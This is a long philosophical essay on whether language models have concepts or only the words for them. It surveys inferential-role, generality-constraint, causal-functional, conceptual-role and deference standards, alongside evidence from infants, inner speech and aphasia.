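# Having a concept and producing the words for it in language models

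## The claim, and how a language model produces words

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which engineers set by training the program on very large collections of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and can explain almost any ordinary concept. If asked what "red" means, a chatbot will write that red is at the long-wavelength end of the visible spectrum, that blood and ripe tomatoes are red, and that people associate the colour with danger and heat. If asked about haiku, it will describe a Japanese verse form that English writers usually set in three lines of five, seven and five syllables. These are good answers, but they don't establish whether the model has the concepts of red and haiku or only the words that people use to explain them.

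People learn red by looking at red things, which a model trained only on text has never done. Haiku are made of words, though, so the model's training text probably included thousands of them (although syllables are sounds, which spelling records poorly). Someone who doubts that the model has the concept of red because it has never seen red therefore needs a different reason to doubt that it has the concept of haiku.

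### The argument from text alone

One common argument for the doubt runs as follows:

1. A person can hold a concept without saying or writing anything, as a mental image or as a silent thought.
2. A language model that learns from text has no mental images.
3. The only thing such a model produces is text.
4. So the model can work with a concept only by writing it out.

The premise about people is fairly safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Words as Mental Paintbrush Handles*, compares the concepts behind words to paintbrushes that people use to draw pictures, such as a green dog, in their own visual cortex. *Whiteboard-of-Thought*, a 2024 paper on giving models a way to reason with pictures, cites evidence that people use images even for abstract concepts. But some people have no mental images, a condition called aphantasia. In Quanta Magazine's *What Happens in a Mind That Can't See Mental Images*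 (2024), the perception researcher Shomstein recalls thinking about an apple's taste, shape and colour while seeing only blackness. Because of her case, the premise has to mention silent thought as well as images.

Christopher Summerfield, writing on the website Big Think, comes close to the argument when he contrasts text-only chatbots with people, whose experience of the world gives them non-linguistic representations. But his contrast is about what a model has to learn from, and he accepts that text-only models have internal representations of the languages they have learned. Benjamin Riley goes further in a passage that *The Larger Language Mistake* quotes and attacks. He argues that a person without language can still think and fall in love, whereas a language model without language is "literally nothing at all". *The Larger Language Mistake* calls this a tautology. It is at least ambiguous,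 because removing language would take away the model's training material, input and output all at once, so it could not show which of them a concept depends on.

The argument is weakest in the step from the third premise to the conclusion. The premise that a model produces only text describes its output, but the conclusion is about what happens before the output. It follows only if a model does nothing with a concept except what appears in its text. A pocket calculator, for example, displays only digits, and we can't tell from them how it multiplies.

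The premise about mental images also needs qualifying. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, thinks that "pure" language models, which learn from text alone, lack anything like the imagination, a workspace in which they could lay out possibilities they have never met. He limits this point to models such as GPT-3 and notes that many later ones, including GPT-4, also take in images. The claim that a language model has never seen anything is therefore false of many current models, but taking in a photograph doesn't show that a model can call up a picture when none is present. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) tested models with text-only instructions. The models read descriptions of a series of transformations and had to say what object resulted, a task psychologists had thought impossible without visual imagery. The best models scored significantly above the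 average of 100 human participants, which was 54.7 percent, so either those models have something that functions like imagery or the task doesn't require it.

### Three readings of the conclusion

The claim "the model works with a concept by writing it out" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

On the constitutive reading, a model has a concept only to the extent that it writes the words for it. Suppose a model is asked what colour results from mixing yellow paint with paint the colour of a fire engine, and it answers "orange". The word "red" appears in neither the question nor the answer. If researchers found something inside the model that stood for red, replaced it with whatever stood for blue, and saw the answer change to "green", that would count against the constitutive reading.

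On the more modest enabling reading, writing the words lets a model do things with a concept that it otherwise could not. Similarly, most people can do long multiplication on paper but few can do it in their heads, though nobody would say that the concept of multiplication is in the paper. If a model solved the same problems just as well without writing intermediate steps, that would be evidence against the enabling reading.

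Under the evidential reading, if a model puts a concept into words well, an observer may infer that it has the concept. A model that defined haiku without error but accepted a limerick as an example would be evidence against this.

The constitutive and evidential readings are easy to confuse because both tie concepts to words. On the constitutive reading, writing is necessary for having a concept, while on the evidential reading, good writing is enough to show that a model has one. A critic who thinks that chatbots merely repeat phrases rejects the evidential reading but doesn't need a view on the constitutive one. All three readings also depend on what it takes to have a concept, which philosophers disagree about.

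### Learning a concept and using it

Riley's remark is most plausible as a claim about learning. During training, the model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual continuation more probable, and the process repeats over a vast number of examples. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) divides training into two stages. Pretraining on internet-scale text produces a model that can continue any text plausibly. Post-training on examples of good replies, and on people's rankings of replies, makes it a usable assistant. If a model acquires the concept of red, it does so during training, and a text-only model does so entirely from language.

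By the time a model uses the concept in an answer, its weights are normally fixed. The management scholar Ethan Mollick points out in *Thinking Like an AI* that models generally learn nothing permanent from their conversations. Someone can explain an invented card game to a chatbot and then play it, but the explanation helps only while it remains in the text that the model is processing. A forum essay, *Why an LLM cannot accumulate concepts*, criticizes models for this, because people build up understanding by talking, whereas what a model writes in dialogue does not change the model. This difference from people is real and bears on how a model acquires concepts, but it leaves open whether a model must write down a concept it already has in order to use it.

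Experiments also show that a language model can learn a concept before it can describe it. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, researchers taught models a concept by adjusting only the numbers that represent a new, made-up word. They then asked the model to describe that word in English, and tested the description by putting it in the word's place and checking whether the model behaved the same way. The made-up word still serves as a label for the concept, so this is not an example of a model having a concept without any word for it.

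### From a sentence to the next word

Mollick uses the unfinished sentence "The best type of pet is a", which is short enough to follow through the whole process.

The program first splits the text into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If each of these common words is a single token, the sentence has seven tokens. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. From then until the end of the process, the model works only with numbers.

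The seven vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises them. The numbers the model computes at a given layer and token position are its activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that the vector at the first layer encodes little more than which token is at that position. So the last of the seven vectors initially encodes little more than the token "a". An operation called attention then adds information from earlier positions, weighted by its relevance. After enough layers, the last vector can reflect that the sentence is about pets and asks for the best one.

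At the top of the stack the model multiplies this last vector, *h*, by a fixed matrix, *W*, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Leaving out a rescaling step:

P(next token | tokens so far) = softmax(*W h*)

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, ending in these probabilities. For Mollick's sentence, the most likely next tokens were "dog", "personal", "subjective" and "cat". The program then picks one, usually with some randomness, so "dog" comes up often but not always. If it picks "dog", it adds that token to the end of the text, and the model runs again on all eight tokens to produce probabilities for the ninth. If it picked "subjective", the rest of the reply would have to continue from that word instead, because a standard model cannot change a token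 once it is in the text. This repeats until the program picks a special token that marks the end of the text.

When a model chooses among 50,000 tokens, the token it feeds back as input carries at most about 16 bits of information, far less than the vector that produced it can hold. Later passes can also use the activations at earlier positions, but information moves only upward through the layers, so the chosen token is the only thing that gets from the top layer back to the bottom. Because the number of layers is fixed, there is a limit to what a model can work out in a single pass.

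Chain of thought uses that route. According to Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, developers now train leading models to write intermediate steps before they answer, which makes the models much more accurate. Asked for 17 times 24, a model might write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, then add the two to get 408. Each line becomes input for later passes. These steps are output tokens even if a company hides them from the user, and under all three readings they count as writing, while activations do not. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) makes the same distinction between text that a model writes to itself while reasoning and patterns that operate silently inside it.

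### Understanding and parroting

That description doesn't include concepts, but this doesn't show that models lack them. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model which predicts tokens does nothing else. The inference leaves out post-training, which optimises models for more than predicting the next token, and it treats the goal that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, and hawks shaped by that process can see. Rejecting the inference still leaves open whether a model grasps any concept, which has to be shown with separate evidence.

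The rival explanation of good answers is parroting, which means producing the right words from learned associations between words, without grasping what they are about. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a blunt version of this explanation, which it calls deflationary. On this view, a model is a giant tally of which words follow which. It continues "The best pet is a" with "dog" or "cat" because those words have often followed that phrase, and it has no grasp of the concepts or facts behind the pattern. A system that knew a lot about pets might continue the sentence the same way, so the output alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

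A small change to the input can change a model's predictions even when a reader would see no change in meaning. When Mollick added an extra space after "pet", "dog" dropped out of the three most likely next tokens. This fits the parroting view, but it is weak evidence because the extra space also changes the tokens the model receives.

Different tests of the same ability can also disagree. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared how people and models describe abstract concepts such as justice. The models relied too heavily on word associations and mentioned too few properties related to emotion and inner states. No model's answers correlated with people's above 0.37, while people's answers correlated with one another's above 0.9. When the models instead rated how strongly such concepts relate to different kinds of experience, they came closer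 to human judgment, and larger models came closer still.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers who answered a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

The answer affects what people can truthfully say about a system's mind. To believe that tomatoes are red, a system needs the concept of red, and to want to avoid being switched off, it needs some concept of being switched off. If a chatbot only parrots, then "it believes" and "it wants" are at best convenient shorthand, and a sentence such as "I would rather you didn't delete me" does not report a preference. Goldstein and Levinstein ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They require both internal representation and robust dispositions to act, so having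 concepts would not be enough for a mind in their sense. Consciousness is a further question, and Anthropic cautions that its research on Claude's internal activity does not tell us whether Claude feels anything.

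## What counts as having a concept

Philosophers have proposed several standards for having a concept, and a language model can meet one of them while failing another. Five come up often in the debate about models, but there are others. Nicholas Shea, for instance, treats a concept as a junction between deliberate reasoning and more specialised stores of information. Standards can also be combined. The standards conflict most when applied to a model that has learned from text alone, even if post-training has since made it into a chatbot.

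### Inferential role

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars held that to grasp a concept is to master the use of a word. In *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Robert Brandom illustrates this with a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever a red thing is in view, as reliably as a human observer would. People can draw conclusions from what the parrot says, as they can from a gauge, but the parrot lacks the concept because it does not treat "red" as following from "scarlet", as implying "coloured" or as incompatible with "green".

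A claim's inferential role is what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. If having a concept requires knowing the inferential role of claims that use it, nobody can have just one concept. Having the concept of red, for example, would require knowing that red things are coloured, which takes the concept of colour.

The argument applies to people as well as parrots. Brandom imagines being trained to sort fragments of ancient pottery into two piles, "ping" and "pong", so that all the Toltec pieces land in one and all the Aztec pieces in the other. If he then switched to saying "Toltec" and "Aztec", he would apply both words correctly without knowing what they meant.

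A text-only model is the reverse case. It can write that scarlet things are red and that nothing is red and green all over, but it can't look at a tomato and report its colour. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks it would be odd to deny that models can make such inferences. They do very well on tests of which sentences follow from which, and most are too small to have memorised more than a fraction of their training text.

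People can also have a concept of something they can't observe. When astronomers first postulated Pluto to explain irregularities in Neptune's orbit, they could only infer claims about it from other claims. Better telescopes later let them see it. A model's concept of red might resemble the astronomers' early concept of Pluto.

But the astronomers could observe plenty of other things. Brandom denies that a whole language could consist of concepts with no observational use, because anyone who talks has to respond to what other people say, and that means recognising some things without inferring them. A text-only model takes in only text, but if a user pastes in a haiku, it can report that the text is a haiku. This is close to what Brandom means by an observation, which is a reliable response to something present, in words that have an inferential role. His essay predates language models and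 doesn't consider such a case, but its argument seems to leave room for a system that observes only text and can use "red" only in inferences.

The harder problem for the standard is that it excludes more than parrots. If having concepts means having mastered words, then infants and animals have none. Donald Davidson accepted a similar conclusion about belief, but many philosophers and psychologists take it as a reason to look for a standard that depends less on language.

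### Whether anyone can hold a model to what it says

Brandom requires more than inference. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), he describes making a claim as committing oneself to it. To understand a claim is to know what the speaker has committed herself to, what would entitle her to the claim, and what is incompatible with it. He calls this practice the game of giving and asking for reasons.

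Brandom's example in the essay on Sellars is a two-year-old who wobbles into the living room and says "The house is on fire". Adults don't generally take the child to be claiming anything. If a five-year-old says it, they ask how she knows and what they should do about it, and so treat her as responsible for what she said. For Brandom, a community decides how much a speaker must understand before others treat her this way. He compares this to the age at which a person's signature binds them to repay a thirty-year bank loan. Some seventeen-year-olds understand such a loan better than some twenty-two-year-olds, but a community can bind only the older ones without being mistaken about what anyone understands.

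Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, asks whether a model that answers "The capital of France is Paris" has said something. Sambrotta (2026) argues in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* that it has only simulated saying something. Sambrotta distinguishes following a rule from behaving in a way that happens to fit it. Adults who correct a child hold her responsible for what she said, whereas training a model makes some sequences of tokens more probable than others. A chatbot may offer reasons and take claims back, but on this view there is nobody to take on the commitment. Similarly, *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes models as supplying candidate moves in the game, while people decide what standing those moves have.

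This argument seems too quick. A description of how a child's brain changes when adults correct her wouldn't mention commitments either, so their absence from a description of training proves little. And if standing as a speaker depends partly on how a community treats someone, facts about training alone can't settle the matter. Other inferentialists are more receptive to language models. Sambrotta cites a 2026 paper by Simonelli as an example of the opposing view, that conceptual understanding could exist without the conscious awareness that animals have. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) recommend Brandom's theory as a way to interpret models, partly because it doesn't start from what a speaker privately intends. They suggest that training on human ratings supplies some of the norms, though they admit that the theory fits awkwardly with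 numerical processing below the level of words.

People can hold a chatbot to a claim for a while by asking for its grounds, pointing out a contradiction and getting a retraction. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried this on one answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He restated the issue in morally loaded terms, then stipulated a research finding that clashed with one of the answer's optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and talked about revising its position, but it did not clearly take responsibility for the claims it withdrew. This is only an illustration, since he tested one answer from one model.

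More generally, a commitment should outlast the conversation in which someone makes it. If a colleague makes a claim on Monday, someone can remind her of it on Tuesday, and she has to defend it or take it back. A chatbot in a new conversation has no record of its earlier claims unless the company has built one in. So a text-only model does well on inferential role, but without such a record, people can hold it to its commitments only within a single conversation.

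### Recombining the parts of a thought

The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition called the generality constraint, which makes no reference to words or communities. Anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" must also be able to think "a is G" and "b is F". For example, someone who can think that the melon is in the sink and the violin is in the attic can also think that the violin is in the sink and the melon is in the attic, however unlikely that is.

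The condition is there because thinking about a melon in a sink should draw on two separate abilities, one for thinking of the melon and one for thinking of things as in the sink. Each ability can then combine with others. A creature that could think only the original two thoughts and never the swapped ones would be more accurately described as having two unstructured responses, like a parrot that has learned two whole phrases by heart.

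Any chatbot can write all four sentences about the melon and the violin, but so can a very short program that fills the blanks in "The ___ is in the ___" from two lists. The constraint is about thoughts, and a system can appear to meet it just by producing sentences. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp distinguishes a creature that can form a new combination only when something in front of it prompts the thought from one that can form it more freely. She also asks whether a creature can do anything useful with the new thought. Her question suggests a better test, in which we tell a model that the violin is in the sink and the tap is running, then ask what needs attention first. If the model answers that the water will damage the violin, it has drawn a consequence from the new thought, which the blank-filling program can't do.

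Even then, a commercial model has read so much that the combination may not be new to it. Researchers get around this by training models on small artificial datasets that leave out certain combinations. Millière and Buckner report that standard models are almost perfect at putting known words into known structures, for example using a noun as an object after seeing it only as a subject. The models fail almost completely on sentences with new structures, such as chains of prepositional phrases longer than any in training. Researchers later attributed much of this failure to accidental patterns in how sentence meanings were written out in the test, and models did significantly better without those patterns. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a model on many small invented languages. It matched people's accuracy on new instructions and made some of the same mistakes, though critics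 then found that it failed on trivial variations.

The melon and violin examples need only new combinations of familiar words in a familiar structure, a kind of task that models handle well. The failures are better evidence of how far the ability extends, though people don't recombine ideas flawlessly either. There is also some evidence about the internal process. Millière and Buckner describe a study by Feng and Steinhardt which found that, on certain tasks, models mark a thing and its attribute with a matching tag in their activations. The parts that a model recombines may be features, which are directions in those activations that each stand for one property or thing.

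There is therefore a good case that a text-only model meets the generality constraint. But the constraint concerns the form of thoughts, and it doesn't explain what makes any thought a thought about violins.

### Causes and functions

Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor explained what an internal state is about in terms of its causes. In the simplest version, a state is about red if red things reliably cause it. The parrot meets this condition fairly well, since a tomato in front of it triggers the right state. A text-only model is connected to red things by a much longer causal chain, in which red things lead people to write about red and their writing shapes the model's weights.

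Simple causal theories have trouble explaining mistakes. In Millière and Buckner's example, flies usually cause a certain brain state in a frog, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state is about whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong when it snaps at a bee. To allow for error, many philosophers add the idea of function. On this view, the frog's state is about flies because evolution favoured it for detecting flies, so the frog is mistaken when a bee triggers it.

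Patrick Butlin applied this idea to language models in 2021. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. A system represents the things it needs information about in order to do its job.
2. The job of a pure text predictor, such as the original GPT-3, is to continue text, and for that it needs information only about words.
3. A chatbot may have a job that concerns the world. If a company builds one to advise patients, for example, it has to work out whether a user has a rash and what the user should do about it.
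4. So the chatbot can represent rashes, while the text predictor represents only the word "rash" and the company it keeps.

A system doesn't gain a function just because someone later finds a use for it. People can prop a door open with a shoe, but that isn't the shoe's function. Likewise, asking a text predictor for medical advice doesn't give it a medical function. Butlin would say that the predictor answers trivia questions correctly because it has information about which sentences are common.

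He too requires the chatbot to do more than represent rashes. It must also meet the generality constraint and share the human concept, despite never having had an itch. He thinks it can, because people constantly use a common language to share concepts of things they know little about.

Søgaard objects to distinguishing predictors from chatbots by their histories. Suppose a company gives a text predictor further training on human feedback, but the model is already so good that the training changes none of its weights. If history made the difference, one of the two identical models would refer to rashes and the other wouldn't. Developers copy models all the time, so some copies would understand language and others wouldn't, depending only on how each was made.

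People who explain representation by function may accept this result. A genuine banknote and a perfect forgery can also be physically identical and differ only in their histories. But one reason to attribute concepts to a system is to explain what it does, and these two models would behave identically. If only one has the concept of a rash, having the concept makes no difference to their answers.

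Millière and Mollo set a standard that covers most of today's chatbots. During post-training, people reward a model for accurate answers, among other things. Millière and Buckner explain that this process could select internal states because they carry correct information about the world. A model could then have the concept of a rash without a camera or a body, and adding a camera wouldn't guarantee that it had the concept. Under a functional standard, a text-only model with only pretraining probably fails, while a chatbot whose post-training rewards true answers may pass.

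### Conceptual role without reference

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning mainly by referring to something. They were replying to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who had argued that a model can't learn meanings from text because it never connects words with things. But people have no difficulty with ideas that refer to nothing, such as an accordion the size of an aphid. They can even decide which part of the city a king of San Francisco would live in.

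Piantadosi and Hill's best example is the postage stamp. Everyone can picture a typical one, but a country could make its stamps of clear glass, or too small to see, or larger than a house for posting very large packages. Nobody considered all these possibilities when learning the term, so what they learned can't be a list of the things it refers to. Piantadosi and Hill think people learn a role instead. Very roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that the letter will reach its destination. The concept depends on others, including payment and delivery, and changes when they do. For example, once credit cards existed, people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them.

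The equation *f* = *ma* works in a similar way. It relates force, mass and acceleration without really defining any of them. People who use it still mean something by it, even though most of them can't say much about what force or mass ultimately is.

If this is right, a model has much of the concept of a stamp when its internal states for stamps, letters and delivery relate to one another in the right way. Piantadosi and Hill, unlike Brandom, don't think that having a concept requires undertaking commitments. They also think that a model's training data and its goal of predicting tokens can't settle whether it has a concept, because we can't tell from either how its internal states relate. A model can learn these relations from text because people used their concepts to write it, much as we can infer gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Piantadosi and Hill cite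 a study by Abdou and colleagues, which found that a model trained on text had recovered key parts of the geometry of colour, meaning how close colours are to one another.

Millière and Buckner point out that Ned Block, an important source for the theory, wanted a conceptual role to run all the way from the senses to behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any ordinary sense. They also mention the problem of holism, which the credit card example illustrates. If "stamp" changes meaning slightly whenever a related concept changes, two people with different beliefs about the post office may not mean the same thing by it. Piantadosi and Hill reply that concepts can grow richer by degrees, as the concept of water did when chemists discovered its composition. This is sensible, but it means they can't give a plain yes or no on whether a model has a concept.

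Another worry is that relations alone may not determine what they relate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, say that a set of vectors can be interpreted in infinitely many ways. An underground map without station names has the same problem, since its pattern of lines might fit several cities. But the more stations and connections the map shows, the fewer cities it will fit.

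Evidence suggests that language has enough connections to help. Søgaard notes that researchers have matched words across languages without a dictionary, by comparing the geometry of two sets of word vectors. That wouldn't work if the relations between words fitted almost any arrangement equally well. But this method only links words to other words, and Søgaard distinguishes this weak kind of reference from reference to the world. By this standard, a text-only model may have nearly all of the concept of a postage stamp, because writing records so much about what stamps are for. It would have less of the concept of red, because the look of the colour is a larger part of the role.

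### Borrowing a concept from other people

People often use concepts they only half understand. Tyler Burge's best-known example, from 1979, is a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a lot about it. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this can't be right, because arthritis affects the joints. The patient accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his leg.

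Burge thinks the patient had a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about a private category that included pains in the thigh. The patient shared the doctor's concept because he used the word as a member of a community in which others knew better than he did what it applied to. In a community where "arthritis" also covered pains in the thigh, a man with the same body and the same history would have had a different concept and a true belief. What goes on inside someone therefore can't fully determine which concept he has.

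A model that has never seen red understands it incompletely, but if communities can make up for gaps in people's understanding, they might do the same for a model. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to names. In a version of their example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She had never heard of Peano before, and her only belief about him is false, because the proof was Gödel's. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, she still says something about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model gets its words in the same way, since its inputs are "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

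The usual reply is that a speaker must intend to follow other people's usage. Saul Kripke, who did much to establish this account of names, observed that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that an intention to take part in a language must be very slight, since most speakers couldn't tell you they had it. They know of no clear argument that a model lacks it.

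Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a general intention to use words as English speakers do isn't enough, because "bat" can mean either the animal or the sports equipment. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and would understand her to mean the sporting kind. Most people would still judge her statement false. What she meant decides which "bat" she used, and deferring to English speakers in general can't, because they use the word both ways.

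The example is persuasive about Sita. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are less persuasive when they argue that a model can't mean one particular kind of bat because it encodes "bat" as the same vector every time. Only the initial embedding is the same every time. By the later layers, the vector in a sentence about caves can differ from the vector in a sentence about cricket. This doesn't prove that a model intends anything, but it means the word's ambiguity isn't a reason to think it can't.

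Some philosophers don't require the intention at all. Millière and Buckner describe Koch's proposal that a model's design, which makes it continue existing patterns of use, plays the role that an intention plays in a person. Pepp thinks mechanical repetition is enough. On that view, a parrot that picked up the word "Peano" from a mathematician would refer to Peano, but nobody would conclude that it had the concept of an Italian mathematician. Burge's patient, besides using the word, already knew a lot about arthritis and was willing to accept correction. Deference can fill gaps in someone's understanding only if they have some understanding already.

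A model can't inherit the reference of every name it uses. Millière and Buckner cite Lederman and Mahowald's observation that a model can draw a picture out of typed characters and invent names for its parts that nobody in the training data ever used for them. Poibeau points out in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model may also refer successfully and still produce false or unstable claims, and Lucy's remark about Peano was false too. The most reasonable conclusion is that a text-only model can probably borrow the reference of "red", but whether it thereby shares the concept depends on whether it has enough of the inferences to count as partly understanding it.

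### Where articulation fits in

Articulation means putting a thought into words, which a model does by writing output tokens. None of the five standards supports the constitutive reading, on which a model has a concept only insofar as it writes the words for it. Brandom's standard comes closest, because it makes concepts depend on language. But it requires an ability, which a person can have without using it. An English speaker, for example, still has the concept of red while she is asleep.

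| Standard | What it demands | The place of articulation |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential role | Treating a claim as following from some claims, supporting others and ruling others out; for Brandom, also being answerable for it | Being able to use the word is necessary, but writing it on each occasion is not. The right word alone is not sufficient. |
| Generality constraint | Being able to recombine the parts of one thought with the parts of others | Neither necessary nor sufficient. A new sentence is evidence, and better evidence if the system draws a consequence from it. |
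| Causal or functional link | An internal state that things of the right kind cause, or that has the function of carrying information about them | Neither necessary nor sufficient. Good text is weak evidence, because information about words might explain it. |
| Conceptual role | Internal states that relate to one another as the concepts do | Neither necessary nor sufficient. Answers are evidence of the relations that produced them. |
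| Deference | Taking up a word from people who use it for the thing, with some understanding of one's own and, on many accounts, an intention to follow their usage | Having acquired the word is necessary, but writing it on each occasion is not. On the most permissive accounts, repeating it is sufficient for reference, though not for having the concept. |

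## Whether people need words to have concepts

People certainly have concepts, so studying people who lack language can test whether concepts depend on words. Infants have not yet learned a language, some deaf children grow up with almost none, and adults can lose it after a stroke. But some philosophers think the question can be settled without such evidence, because they believe a creature without language couldn't think at all.

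### Davidson's argument

In *Thought and Talk* (1975), Donald Davidson made the best-known argument that thought requires language. In his view, a creature has beliefs, desires or any other thoughts only if it can interpret what someone else says. If concepts are the parts of thoughts, then on this view a creature without language has no concepts. Davidson allowed that people can have thoughts they can't find words for, and he didn't equate thinking with silent talking.

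He considers a dog whose owner, Mr Smith, is the president of a bank. We say the dog knows that its owner is home. But does it know that Mr Smith is home, or that the president of the bank is? With a person we could ask, but with a dog we have no idea how to decide. Davidson admits that this shows only a lack of evidence about what the dog thinks. His main argument goes further:

1. A creature that has any thoughts has beliefs.
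2. To have a belief, a creature must understand that it could be mistaken, so it needs the concept of belief.
3. It can get the concept of belief only by interpreting speech.
4. So only a creature that can interpret speech has thoughts.

The third step is the least obvious. Suppose a traveller notices that the locals say a certain sentence whenever it rains, and she concludes that it means "It's raining". One dry afternoon, a man says it while a sprinkler is wetting his window. The traveller can keep her translation if she supposes he is mistaken. To interpret anyone, she has to distinguish what a speaker takes to be true from what is true, and Davidson thinks we understand belief only through its role in explaining that difference. The example makes it plausible that an interpreter needs the concept of belief, but it doesn't show that interpreting others is the only way to get the concept.

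In *Davidson's Master Argument*, Adina Roskies looks for a meaning of "concept of belief" that would make both the second step (having beliefs requires the concept of belief) and the third step (having that concept requires language) true. Suppose it means being able to recognise that someone else has a false belief. Most developmental psychologists think children can't do this until about four, but children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". On that view, they have beliefs without the concept, so the second step is false. Some newer experiments suggest that infants recognise false beliefs before they can talk. If so, the third step is false instead.

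The phrase could also mean something weaker, understanding that one may be wrong about the world. Davidson suggested in another essay that surprise is a sign of this. In a 1992 experiment that Roskies describes, five-month-old infants watched someone put a toy behind a screen and then add a second toy. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations. If looking longer shows surprise in Davidson's sense, then such surprise doesn't require language.

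A defender of Davidson could reply that the infants noticed a mismatch without understanding that they had been wrong. In *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, Diana Couto (2022) makes a similar point about vervet monkeys. Young vervets often give the wrong alarm call, and adults seem to correct them, but a young monkey could improve without grasping that its earlier calls were mistakes. Davidson likewise compared toilet training a child to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow. But the more the concept of belief demands, the harder it is to accept that nobody can believe anything without it, even if it becomes easier to accept that only speakers have it.

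Couto thinks Davidson meant to deny only that we could ever confirm that animals think, not that they do. This would make his position more modest, but it doesn't fit well with the essay, in which Davidson considers stopping at the lack of evidence but says he thinks there is more to be said against thought without speech. Even if thought needs a language, it might not need one that anybody speaks. As Roskies points out in *Minor arguments*, Jerry Fodor believed that thinking takes place in an inner "language of thought", which an animal could have without understanding English.

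### From talking aloud to inner speech

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, writing in the 1930s, was interested in how words change a child's thinking. Young children often talk to themselves. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget took this for an immature form of conversation that children grow out of. Vygotsky thought children were directing themselves with speech they had learned from other people.

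On his account, a child first talks with others, then talks aloud to herself, then mutters or whispers, and finally talks silently in her head, which psychologists call inner speech. Buckner gives the example of tying shoelaces, which many cultures teach with a rhyme. A child who recites a line about rabbit ears as she makes the loops uses the words to remember the order of the steps and keep her attention on the next one. Later she may only mutter the rhyme or run through it in her head.

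The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) notes that critics have questioned the evidence for Vygotsky's sequence. But even if the sequence is right, a child who recites a rhyme about her laces can already see the laces and move them. The sequence explains how words come to assist thinking, but it is no reason to suppose that thinking begins with words.

Adults seem to use inner speech too. In one experiment that Buckner cites, adults had to repeat sentences while working out which way they were facing. They did worse than usual when they had to combine the geometry of their surroundings with another kind of cue. But people who report almost no inner speech can still reason. Nedergaard and Lupyan found that such people were worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but not noticeably worse at switching between tasks. Inner speech is probably one of several aids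 to thinking, and people can manage without it, much as some people manage without mental images.

### Thinking about thoughts

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes a narrower claim than Davidson's. He accepts that thinking itself doesn't take place in English or any other public language, but he argues that we need words to think about our own thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he believes we can examine a thought only through a sentence that might express it.

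Someone who believes that the library closes on Mondays, and realises that it is Monday, may stay at home. She has acted on two beliefs without considering either. If she then wonders whether the first belief is still a good reason to stay at home, she has to think about the belief itself and what follows from it. Bermúdez thinks that a sentence lets her do this because its structure shows how one thought supports or rules out another. A mental picture of a locked door wouldn't show whether the library is always closed on Mondays or just closed today.

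In his second step, Davidson argues that having beliefs requires thinking about beliefs. Bermúdez rejects this requirement, so he can accept that infants and animals think while still holding that thinking about thoughts requires words. This makes his claim harder to refute with experiments on infants. The better test is whether people who have lost their words can still think about thoughts.

### Reasoning without language

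Aphasia is a loss of language that usually follows a stroke or other brain damage. In severe cases, people lose both vocabulary and grammar, and can't put their thoughts into sentences or understand other people's sentences. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews studies of people with severe aphasia. Some of them can still do mathematics, solve logical problems, find their way around, judge how objects and events relate, and work out causes and what someone else believes. The researchers checked that the patients had a problem with language and not just with hearing or moving their mouths.

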